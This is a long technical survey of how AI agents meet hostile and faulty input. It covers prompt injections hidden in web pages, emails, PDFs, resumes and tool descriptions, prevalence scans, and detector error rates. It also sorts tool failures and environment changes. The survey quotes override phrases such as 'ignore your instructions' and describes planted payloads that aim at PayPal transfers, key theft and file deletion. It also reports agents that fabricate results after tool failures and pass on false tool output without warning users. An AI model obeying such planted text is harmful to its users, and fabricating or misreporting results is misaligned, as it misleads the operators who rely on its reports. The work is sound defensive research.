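Hostile text can be present in one form of a web page, such as the HTML source, the picture that a browser draws from it, or the plain text that many agents extract, and absent from another. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes publishing a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI models. Text extraction dropped two of them, one in an HTML comment and one in an image's description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, including one that the page displayed in white letters on a white background.

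Scanning both a page's source and its extracted text is worthwhile. The source shows any styling that hides a passage from people, which is good evidence of intent. Extraction removes that clue but leaves the words the model will get. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on the same pages in three text forms. One open model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single form and 87.7% when a flag in any form counted, though its false alarms presumably add up in the same way. Language is another clue, since the planted text shared no language with the surrounding page in 24.4% of the paper's cases.

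In email, a detector can also check the sender's address and whether the sending server had permission to use it. Neither check helps if an attacker has taken over a real supplier's account. HTML emails can contain hidden text, as web pages can. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test in which Forcepoint, a security company, built an email summarizer without defences and redirected it with hidden text. Inboxes are private, so only mail providers and operators could count how often such emails arrive.

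For PDFs and similar documents, the most useful check compares the displayed page with the text that software extracts from it. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes earlier work on this mismatch, including fonts altered so that the displayed character differs from the extracted one. Some mismatches are innocent, since watermarks, decorative lettering and template leftovers can all add text to the file that isn't visible on the page.

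Prompt injections are hard to detect in code repositories and technical manuals because these are full of legitimate instructions. A detector can read a file's text, and the repository's history shows who added a line and when, but "run this command first" is normal in an installation guide. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), the detector Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% of attacks in retrieved documents but also flagged 69% of harmless documents, mostly documentation and how-to text.

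The same problem is worse for tool descriptions, because their purpose is to tell the model when and how to use a tool. Comparing a description's fingerprint with the reviewed version's is probably more useful than looking for commands. This catches later changes to the description, but it misses descriptions that were hostile from the start and tools whose behaviour changes while their descriptions stay the same.

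### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each monthly snapshot of the archive holds 2 to 3 billion pages. Google narrowed them down in three stages:

1. Software searched for known phrases such as "if you are an AI" and variations on "ignore your instructions".
2. Gemini, Google's AI model, classified the intent of each suspicious passage and judged whether it belonged to the document's subject or looked out of place.
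3. People reviewed the results.

The later stages were necessary because most of the first-stage matches were harmless. Research papers, security articles and teaching material quote the same phrases that attackers use. The passages that remained mostly fell into six categories:

- *Pranks*, such as an invisible request that the AI system change its tone.
- *Helpful guidance*, in which a site's author asked AI summaries to include some relevant context.
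- *Search promotion*, meant to make AI assistants recommend one business over others. Automated marketing software seemed to have written some of these.
- *Deterring AI agents*. Most simply told agents to stay away, but one tried to send them to a page that streams text without end.
- *Data theft*. Google found few of these, and its example was apparently a site author's experiment.
- *Destruction*, such as commands to delete all the files on a user's machine. Google thought its example unlikely to succeed.

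Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also didn't mention adjusting for the size of the snapshots, which could matter because one may be 50% larger than another. The increase is some evidence of growing interest among attackers, but a weak basis for a forecast.

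The method also has limits. A search for known phrases misses new wording and forged data. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, so the scan covered little social media. An archive of pages can't show how many agents read them or what those agents did.

### Other counts of planted text

In the same week, Forcepoint published its own findings in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten planted texts the company found on live sites by searching for similar phrases. One contained step-by-step directions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others contained requests for a secret key, or for credit and publicity for the site's author.

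The two companies disagree about how organised this activity is. Google mostly saw individual site authors running experiments or pranks. Sewani saw the same templates on several sites and inferred organised tooling, although people copying text from one another would produce the same pattern. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

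Sewani's and Google's schemes also differ on what counts as an attack. One of Sewani's ten cases is a hidden notice saying that the copyright owner forbids AI systems to answer questions about the page and that they should write a poem about corn instead. Sewani classifies it as a denial-of-service attack. Under Google's scheme, it would probably count as deterring AI agents, which is separate from the malicious category.

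Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March. In its data, the most common aims of the attacks were to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), to destroy data (14.2%) and to get past AI content moderation (9.5%). Without totals, these shares can't show how common any of the attacks is. Unit 42's most elaborate case was a scam advertisement with 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The group knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a deployed ad checker. The $5,000 PayPal page appears in both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's, so adding the two lists would count at least one page twice.

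The best available figure for prevalence comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases. Validation confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches, fewer than half. The confirmed texts were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million.

The 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts, because one site operator can add the same text to thousands of pages. Operators had planted 80.6% of the texts on their own sites, often to keep AI crawlers away or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 texts were attempts to steal information, even after the researchers added finds from two other search services. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of the page, so an agent that reads only the page's text would never receive them.

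### Text that an agent actually met

All of these scans measure how much hostile content people have planted, not how often agents encounter it. Thousands of planted pages may have no AI visitors, while one that ranks high in search results could reach a great many runs. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. Finding such a site doesn't show that any customer's agent had visited it.

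*BrowseSafe++* is better evidence of encounters because Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, began with pages that a deployed browser agent had read. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the agent's own classifier flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added a daily sample of pages that matched suspicious phrases. After they removed duplicates, 1,092,957 suspect pages remained. Three AI models then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages (5.3%) that were judged to be injections in at least four of the six votes.

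Deployed agents encounter planted instructions in large numbers, but the 5.3% figure is only the share of *suspect* pages that contained an injection. Calculating an encounter rate would require data on everything the agent was exposed to, including repeat encounters. The 58,036 figure counts distinct pages because duplicates were removed. An operator with complete logs could calculate the rate for its own site.

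Most of these texts seem weak in their original form. When Chen and colleagues replayed them against seven agents in a sandbox, the texts succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, models obeyed planted text in at most 8% of trials, and in about 1% or fewer when the page kept its structure.

The rate of prompt injection varies greatly by channel, and job applicants have an obvious motive to attempt it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 resumes that had reached real hiring systems and flagged 2,030 (about 1%) for hidden text meant to influence the screening. More than 90% of these contained forged data, such as invisible lists of skills or invented experience, with no instruction. By the paper's figures, only about 7 resumes in 10,000 contained a planted instruction,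 which is still nearly a hundred times the rate for web pages.

The true share could be somewhat below Zhang and colleagues' 1% or well above it, so they seem too confident in calling that figure a conservative lower bound. They estimate their detector's precision at 86%, which implies about 280 false alarms among the 2,030 resumes it flagged. They found no missed cases in a sample of 100 resumes that had passed as clean, but with a sample that small, up to about 3% of the passed resumes could still be missed cases.

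### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a site's agents read 1,000,000 documents, of which 20 are hostile. The site has a detector with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 18 of the 20 hostile documents and about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless ones. Its precision is 18 out of 1,018, or 1.8%. In general, with sensitivity $s$, false-positive rate $f$ and a share $p$ of hostile documents,

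$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is tiny, the second term makes up most of the denominator. The site could remove all 20 hostile documents and still get about 1,000 alarms, so the number of alarms barely depends on how many threats arrived. If the hostile share were 7 in 10,000, as for instructions in resumes, the same detector's precision would be about 39%.

A second stage can help a great deal. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones:

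| | Hostile | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents read | 20 | 999,980 | |
| Flagged by the first stage | 18 | about 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Kept by the second stage | about 17 | about 20 | about 46% |

At two minutes per alarm, a person would need 34 hours to review the output of the first stage and a little over an hour to review the output of the second. Adding the second stage causes the site to miss one more document on average, for a total of about three of the 20.

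The second stage works this well only if it uses different evidence from the first. If both stages read the same text with similar models, the second will often wrongly flag the same passages as the first. If 20% of the false alarms passed the second stage instead of 2%, precision would be about 8%. The resume detector uses different evidence in each stage. The first stage looks for text that a person couldn't see, such as tiny type or letters close to the background colour, and sends on only about 2% of resumes. A language model then reads only the hidden passages and judges whether someone meant to manipulate the screening.

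Tests on artificial mixtures overstate a detector's precision when injections are more common in the test than in real use. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates that one detector's precision falls from 89% when one input in ten is an injection to 7% when one input in a thousand is. At 20 injections per million inputs, the same arithmetic gives a precision of about 0.15%.

### Measured error rates

The invented detector above is better than most real ones. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured fifteen detectors on the kind of text that they would screen inside an agent. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulated environments for testing agents, without any attack present, so that every flag on those results was a false alarm. Liu then inserted published attacks and measured how many each detector caught when its threshold allowed false alarms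 on 1% of harmless results. A third test, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with attacks inserted. Six of the fifteen show the range:

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
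| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, and the others use the 1% threshold. A message confirming a password change triggered one of PIGuard's false alarms. PIGuard's false-alarm rate on AgentDojo was 29.5%, which would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks because one task usually involves several tool results.

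A team that chose its detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which catches almost nothing on AgentDojo. Liu attributes this failure to PIGuard's training data. PIGuard was trained on full BIPIA inputs, while Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent tests, was trained on attacks inside text that resembles tool results. The form of the input seems to matter more than the wording of the attack, since when attacks appeared inside unfamiliar tool results, PIGuard did no better on those whose text was in its training data than on new ones.

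Formatting can also cause false alarms. Removing tables, badges and other markup from README files, the introductory pages of code repositories, cut PIGuard's false alarm rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%.

A detector with a zero in the table may still raise many false alarms in use. Horizon-Labs raised none on 339 AgentDojo results, but a detector that flags 0.9% of harmless results would do the same about one time in twenty. At that rate, a million harmless documents would produce 9,000 false alarms. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a site would need about 3,000 harmless results with no flags. It can collect these from its own agent, as Liu also recommends, so that they have the right format.

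Large general-purpose models detect most injections but raise many false alarms. In Chen and colleagues' tests on HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of injections but flagged 14.3% of clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4.0%. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector that the researchers trained, caught about 98% and flagged 1.35%. It cost roughly $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 or more for the frontier models. However, BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on other pages from the same collection, so Liu's finding suggests that it may do worse on pages from other sources. If 20 pages per million are hostile, even a 1.35% false-alarm rate would produce about 13,500 false alarms for every 20 true ones.

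All these figures come from fixed sets of attacks, and attackers who adapt to a detector will lower its sensitivity.

Recognising an attack also doesn't ensure that a model will resist it. Chen and colleagues planted instructions in web pages and showed models each page twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the planted instruction, it had flagged the same page in the classification test. A detector's flag therefore doesn't show that the agent handled the attack safely.

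### Malformed inputs that nobody planted

None of the prevalence studies above counted damaged or outdated files, although an agent that handles business documents probably meets them more often than it meets attacks. A file counts as outside content even if the agent's own user uploads it. Garbled results from the agent's tools raise similar problems, but the remedy there lies with the tool. For files and documents, ordinary validation checks catch a good deal, and each has a gap:

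| Problem | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or incomplete file | Compare its checksum, row count and total with the sender's figures | Mistakes the sender made before calculating those figures |
| Wrong encoding | Decode strictly, and reject invalid bytes | Wrong characters that are nonetheless valid |
| Value in the wrong format | Check its type and range, and compare it with a second source | A wrong value that looks plausible, if no second source exists |
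| Oversized content | Set limits on size and loading time, and log every cut | Whatever lay beyond the cut |
| Contradictory instructions | Compare each key fact with a record that the operator has named as authoritative | Conflicts with a document that the agent never opened |
| Outdated instructions | Check the effective date, the version and any notice of replacement | Undated documents, and old text in a newly saved file |

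Damage is easier to detect in some file formats than in others. An Excel workbook contains checksums, short codes calculated from its contents, so a damaged one usually fails to open. A CSV file, which is a table in plain text, normally has no checksums. If a transfer stops after 600 of 1,000 rows, the supplier-payment agent receives a valid but shorter table, pays 600 suppliers and reports success. The agent could detect the missing rows if the sender also supplied a row count.

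An encoding is the rule that turns bytes into characters. If a file stores the supplier name Müller in UTF-8, the modern standard, and software reads it with an older Western European encoding, the agent receives "MÃ¼ller". The software reports no error because nearly every byte stands for some character in the older encoding. Digits have the same codes in both encodings, so amounts are still read correctly, but the name no longer matches the supplier list and the agent may create a second account for the same supplier. Strict decoding catches the reverse mistake, reading the older encoding as UTF-8, because the older encoding's single byte for "ü" is invalid in UTF-8.

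Number formats can also cause silent errors. "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty in Germany and one and a quarter in Britain, and a check that the field contains a number passes either way. Comparing the value with the purchase order would show which was meant.

Oversized content also makes hostile text harder to detect. Many injection detectors process only the first few hundred words. Others split a document into overlapping windows and flag it if any window looks suspicious, so longer documents are more likely to trigger false alarms. If each of $N$ windows has a false-positive rate $p$ and the windows are treated as independent, the chance of flagging a harmless document is $1-(1-p)^N$. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a 1% false-positive rate per window becomes 98% for a document of 2,000 words and 402 windows. In its measurements, the false-positive rate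 rose from 6% for texts of 20 words to 58% for texts of 250 words. An operator should therefore set the detection threshold for the lengths its agents read, and record whether the detector processed the whole document.

Contradictory and outdated instructions are the hardest to catch because the file itself isn't malformed. Suppose a company's old policy lets the agent pay invoices under $5,000 without approval, and a new policy lowers the limit to $1,000. If the agent's search finds only the old document, it can't detect the conflict. A date check works if the document has an effective date. The file's own date is less reliable, since copying a document can make it look new. A language model can compare documents for conflicts, but it will also report some that don't exist. When Zhang and colleagues used a model to compare displayed resumes with their extracted text, only 48% of the cases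 that the model alone flagged were real. In the false cases, the model had often reported visible text as hidden.

A contradiction may also result from an attack. If an invoice gives a different bank account from the one on file, the supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have written the invoice. The validation check finds the conflict in both cases but doesn't show which one occurred. The reviewer should record the intent behind the contradiction as unknown until someone has called the supplier on a number the company already had.

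## Detecting tool failures and changes in the environment

If a payment server refuses a call, the agent gets an error message and the trace has an entry that software can count. But if a balance tool returns last week's figure, the call looks successful both to the agent and in the trace. Detecting the stale figure requires outside evidence, such as another source for the same balance or a test question whose answer the operator already knows.

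### Content failures and timing failures

Engineers distinguish a fault, the cause of a problem, from a failure, which is what the user of the service observes. A full disk on a supplier's server is a fault, and the error message that reaches the agent is a failure. If another company runs the tool, the agent's operator can often see only the failure.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, sort the failures of MCP tools into two classes. In a content failure, a result arrives but is wrong or unusable. In a timing failure, the result arrives too late or never. The two classes contain six modes, shown here with invented examples from the supplier-payment agent:

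| Mode | Class | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | Content | The balance tool returns $10,410 instead of $10,140 | Compare the value with an independent source |
| Incorrect output | Content | The tool returns a different supplier's balance | Compare with an independent source, or make a test call with a known answer |
| Invalid output | Content | The amount arrives as the text "N/A", although the tool's description promises a number | Validate every result against the declared format |
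| Explicit error | Content | The bank's server replies "access denied" | Count the error fields in the trace |
| Delayed response | Timing | A lookup that normally takes two seconds takes 30 | Compare the duration with the tool's usual range |
| Silent drop | Timing | The tool never replies | Set a time limit, and log an error when it expires |

An explicit error counts as a content failure because something does arrive, even though the agent can't use it. A silent drop is not a silent failure in this report's sense, because a silent failure returns a plausible result. Minor mistakes and most incorrect outputs are silent failures. Minor mistakes and incorrect outputs differ in degree, and the same checks detect both, so an operator could reasonably merge the two modes.

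Format validation is easy to run and catches invalid outputs, but it passes any wrong number that has the right format. Catching those requires a second, independent source. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives the example of a data tool that attaches a plausible amount to the wrong store. An agent that repeats the calculation or consults the same unreliable source makes more tool calls but gets no new information. Two balance tools that read the same database count as one source.

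A timeout shows that no reply arrived in time, but not whether the tool did what the agent asked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines cases in which a tool carries out an action but the agent receives an error or a timeout. If the action was a payment to a supplier and the agent tries again, it may pay the supplier twice. The software should look for the payment in the bank's records before logging a failure. Until it has checked, the threat record should list the result of the call as unknown.

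Incomplete results are easy to overlook because they have no failure mode of their own. Under the definitions above, a search that omits some invoices without warning is an incorrect output. Partial data may deserve a separate label, because in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) it was the fault most likely to lead to fabrication, where the agent confidently states a result it never obtained. The fabrication rate reached 38% with partial data, compared with 6% to 26% across all runs with faults. As with a truncated file, checking the results against a row count from the source would show that records are missing.

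### How long a failure lasts

Failures also differ in persistence. A permanent failure recurs on every call until somebody intervenes. A transient failure is brief and clears up without help. An intermittent failure comes and goes, usually in bursts. Any of the six modes can take any of these forms, as three of them show:

| | Permanent | Transient | Intermittent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The agent's password has expired | The server is busy for a second | The server runs out of memory every few hours and then restarts |
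| Incorrect output | A conversion tool has the wrong exchange rate stored | The agent reads a balance while the bank is updating it | One of several servers sometimes answers from an old copy of the data |
| Silent drop | A firewall discards every request | The network loses one reply | Replies disappear whenever traffic is heavy |

The reviewer can't tell from a single call whether a tool failure is persistent, so they have to look at later calls to the same tool, and should enter "unknown" if there were none. Retries by the agent's own software can also hide failures. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that Google's agent development kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. The trace should contain every attempt, because a site that logs only the last one will miss any transient failure that cleared on a retry.

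### Failures in public bug reports

To find out which failures people report, Iannillo and colleagues collected 1,774 repositories of MCP servers in September 2025 from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code and bug reports. They took up to 200 recent issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) from each repository and assembled the discussions into threads. After they removed duplicates, build problems and other unsuitable material, 57,240 threads remained. GPT-4o classified each thread by mode and persistence. Two researchers also labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand, with high agreement.

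Most of the threads, 42,411 of them, did not describe a failure at all. The shares below are of the 13,824 that described one with a clear mode and persistence:

| Mode | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
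| Delayed response | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |
| Total | 12,616 | 1,104 | 104 | 100% |

Explicit errors made up about 71% of the reported failures, content failures without an error message 19%, and timing failures 10%. About 91% of the failures were permanent and fewer than 1% were transient.

An operator shouldn't expect the same proportions in its own traces. People report a bug only if they notice it, and usually only if they can reproduce it. Someone will soon report a tool that stops working for everyone, but hardly anyone reports a timeout that disappeared on the second try. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat their distribution as a stress profile, not as an estimate of how often tools fail in operation. They point out that most of the 520 software faults in a study of NASA missions were also reliably reproducible, but the share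 there was 61%, well below 91%.

Two other biases probably matter. A wrong value that nobody notices produces no report, so the 19% for content failures without an error message is likely to be too low. Each thread also describes one problem, however many calls it affected, so a broken login that blocks 50,000 calls counts the same as a rounding mistake in a single document.

### An experiment with injected faults

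Iannillo and colleagues then used this distribution to test agents. They built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It either injects a fault into a call or lets the call through, and it logs every fault. It can return an error, alter some words in a genuine reply, change the type of a value, wait 30 seconds before answering, or never answer.

The experiment ran each of 25 tasks three times for every combination of three agent frameworks, two models and three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. The agents worked without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, or with the injector producing faults. Only the last condition, with 450 runs, had faults switched on. In 55 of those runs no fault occurred, either because the agent called no tool or because the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never fired. A language model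 graded the results.

The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the injector passive to 3.23 with faults. Even so, between 88% and 97% of the runs with faults ended with an answer, depending on the model and framework. An operator that tracked only how many tasks its agents finished would have seen a small drop and missed most of the decline in scores.

Much of the 60% drop in scores, though, probably reflects how heavily the tasks depended on working tools rather than how badly agents handle failures. In most runs, the injector drew a permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every later call to any tool. An agent whose tools all return errors can't get the data it needs, and the grading gave little credit for saying so. In one task that required map data, the agent reported that it couldn't query the search tool, offered to try another approach,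 and scored zero on every measure. In another run, the agent ignored the unit-conversion tool, did the sums from memory, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

The larger model, gpt-oss-120B, was no more tolerant of faults than gpt-oss-20B. It did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score, and it finished 91.1% of the runs that had faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. Both comparisons are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share kept runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a real advantage. The frameworks seemed to differ more, with scores falling least under LangChain. But LangChain runs received only 2.3 faults on average, compared with 8.6 for the framework whose scores fell most, so better error handling may not be the whole reason.

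These results generalise only a little, because both models are open models from one family, running on consumer hardware with a limited context, and each task used a single MCP server. They are a reason not to assume that a bigger model will cope better with broken tools, but they can't show how frontier models behave. They also provide almost no evidence about brief failures, since only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence on these. It rejected tool calls at random, as an unstable network might, and performance fell noticeably when only 10% of calls failed.

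In the experiment, permanent incorrect outputs had a weight of 12.5% in the injector's settings but made up 28.9% of the faults it produced. The agents kept using tools that seemed to work, so runs with this fault had an average of 7.5 faulty replies, compared with 4.2 for runs with permanent explicit errors. A site that counts faulty calls instead of encounters will therefore give extra weight to any silent failures it detects.

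### Where the faults come from

The six modes describe what the agent receives, but repairing a tool also requires knowing the cause. Three taxonomies sort faults by where they arise. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) covers faults that appear while an MCP server is running. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) also includes problems with installing and configuring a server. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) covers faults in the agents' own software.

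| | Running MCP servers | MCP servers, including set-up | Agent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Material | 833 fault threads | 407 issues | 385 faults, sampled from 13,602 issues and code changes |
| Structure | 11 categories, 27 subcategories | 5 categories | 34 fault types in 4 groups, plus 12 root causes |
| Largest shares | Tools 23.0%; data and schemas 17.6%; state and configuration 17.2% | Between server and tools 31.7%; between server and host application 28.6%; the server's own set-up 27.5% | Root causes: mismatched data formats 28.0%; changed dependencies 21.9% |

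The percentages aren't comparable because the studies had different scopes. Owotogbe and colleagues excluded 489 threads about build and environment errors, while Taraghi and colleagues counted many such problems as a large category. The study of faults in agent software includes many that are not external threats, such as a framework that fails to stop a loop. Its more external root causes are changed dependencies, unstable interfaces to model providers (11.6%) and unstable outside services (3.3%).

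Despite these differences, all three studies found many faults at the points where one component passes data to another. Both MCP studies also found tools that reported success when they had failed. Owotogbe and colleagues describe servers that returned well-formed success messages after something had gone wrong, and Taraghi and colleagues found five issues in which a tool logged an operation as successful although it had no effect. The lack of an error field is therefore weak evidence that a call worked.

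Bug counts are also a poor guide to what developers encounter. Problems with handling a tool's response account for only 18 of the 419 labels (about 4%) that Taraghi and colleagues assigned, but two thirds of the developers they surveyed had encountered these problems, more than for any other fault. Security faults were fairly rare in the threads that Owotogbe and colleagues studied, but developers they surveyed rated some of these faults as severe.

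The survey by Owotogbe and colleagues had 55 respondents, a response rate of under 5%. According to the abstract, respondents had encountered an average of 20 of the 27 fault subcategories, but the detailed results give an average of 44%, or about 12. The questionnaire listed 45 faults, which the researchers later merged into 27, and 44% of 45 is about 20, so the abstract may have combined the old count with the new total. The study also shares several authors and its starting list of 1,774 repositories with the MCP-Injector study, so the two should not count as independent evidence about which faults are common.

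### Whether agents notice wrong results

An agent reads every result it receives, so the problems it reports can be used to detect tool failures with little extra work. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how well this works by running six models through 24 multi-tool tasks. In some runs, a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter name. In others, it returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. A language model that was not told where the faults were then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

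Agents reacted to 91.3% of the explicit errors and 58.8% of the wrong values. However, they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs without an injected fault, so the 58.8% overstates how well they distinguish wrong values from correct ones. Suppose a tool returns 1,000 results, of which 10 are silently wrong. At those rates, the agent would question about 6 of the wrong results and about 265 of the correct ones, so only about 2% of its reports would be right. Some of the reports in the fault-free runs may have concerned real errors in the test environment, so the true precision could be somewhat higher.

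Agents also use wrong results that they have reason to doubt. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) measured how often plausible false content planted in the results of three tools reached the final answers of 14 models. The average was 68.0% for web search, 40.1% for summaries by a second AI model, and 35.5% for a tool that runs calculations. On search questions that a model could answer correctly without a tool, it still gave the false answer 56.4% of the time. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the false search results. Some reasoning traces contained the correct answer, but the agent passed on the false one and rarely warned the user.

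These studies had different results on whether it helps to ask an agent to check its results. In Kraishan's tests, an added instruction made no difference to how often agents noticed a problem. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify reduced the use of false content for all three tools. The difference may come from the tasks, since a model can check a capital city or a sum without the tool but has no other source for a customer's bank balance.

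Agents seem to handle a tool failure much better when they are told about it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when they are notified of it, and that they invent values mostly when nothing in the input states that the tool failed. Operators therefore have a practical reason to run format checks and enforce time limits outside the model. When a check fails, the software can replace the bad result with an explicit error, which the agent is more likely to act on and which the trace will record.

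Other benchmarks differ in whether and how they test unreliable tools. Despite its name, *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether agents make proper use of tools that work. Its 750 main tasks return values that a model wouldn't guess, and an agent scores well by trusting them. The best model did so in 86% of cases. This habit is useful when the tools work, but it would also lead an agent to accept a silent failure. ToolMaze is more relevant to detecting failures because it tests both reported and unreported errors, each in brief and lasting forms. Kraishan reports that agents in ToolMaze recovered least often when the tool gave no error. MCP-Atlas injects no faults and runs its tasks against live MCP servers, so any rate limits or format mismatches come from the servers themselves.

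### Changes in the environment

A tool can also work exactly as its maker intends and still cause trouble, because it no longer works the way the agent or its operator expects. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists four things that change underneath an agent: the model, the tools' interfaces, the protocols that connect them, and packaged skills. Websites and permissions belong on the list too. Each kind of change can produce several of the six failure modes:

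| Change | What the agent may encounter | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered interface or schema | Rejected calls, or accepted calls with a new meaning | Compare stored tool descriptions |
| Redesigned website | A missing button, or a value from the wrong part of the page | Read a known value from a known page every day |
| Revoked permission | An "access denied" error, or a shorter list with no error | Request a record that the agent should be able to read |
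| Access block | A page that asks for proof of being human, sometimes with a normal success code | Look for an element that the real page always contains |
| Silent model update | The same inputs, but different decisions or output formats | Track the responding model's name, and repeat a fixed set of tasks |
| Silent tool update | An unchanged description, but different behaviour | Make test calls with known answers |

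Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) tested remote MCP servers from 1,869 repositories every week for three months. The share of servers that worked fell from 72.7% at the start to 52.0% by week 12. The paper attributes this mainly to compatibility conflicts, though abandoned hobby projects may have contributed. It also compared old and new releases of 515 servers and found that, by the latest release, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

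Many of these old releases no longer ran, so to measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the code of 123 servers to imitate the changes they had observed. They gave agents the same tasks before and after the rewrite. GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Added and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing tools that the task didn't need had little effect. Real updates may differ from these imitations, although the researchers found the two similar in content.

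Experience with an old version of a tool can make an agent perform worse after the tool changes. In *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), agents with a memory of earlier runs often called fewer tools after a change but also completed fewer tasks. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) found that letting agents build up skills helped at first but didn't help them adapt consistently as the tools kept changing. When a tool changes, an operator should therefore find the notes in the agent's memory that describe the old version.

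None of these studies measures what happens when a website changes its layout or blocks an agent, so their figures shouldn't be used to estimate it. A website has no declared interface to compare, and its owner may want to keep agents out, as did many of the people who planted the text found in scans of the web. Taraghi and colleagues provide some evidence on revoked permissions, having found 11 issues about what a tool had permission to do and 8 about its login. The hardest revoked permission to detect would be one where the tool omits the records an agent is no longer allowed to see and returns the rest, because a shorter list looks like an ordinary result.

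### Comparing stored tool descriptions

An MCP server supplies a description of each tool and the format of its inputs, so a change to either is easy to detect:

1. When someone approves a tool, the software saves its name, description and formats, together with the server's version and the date.
2. The software puts the fields into a standard order, so that rearranging them doesn't count as a change, and computes a fingerprint of the result.
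3. It computes the fingerprint again whenever it connects to the server, and whenever the server announces a new list of tools.
4. If the fingerprints differ, it logs the change and shows a reviewer the old and new versions side by side.

An update can keep all old calls working and still widen what the agent may do, so the reviewer should not approve a change just because old calls still work. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines such updates. For example, a payment tool might gain an optional field for repeating a payment every month. The agent can then commit the company to payments that nobody considered when they approved the tool. The paper's pilot found such changes in 20 of 228 pairs of successive releases, from six servers. It does not estimate how common they are across all servers.

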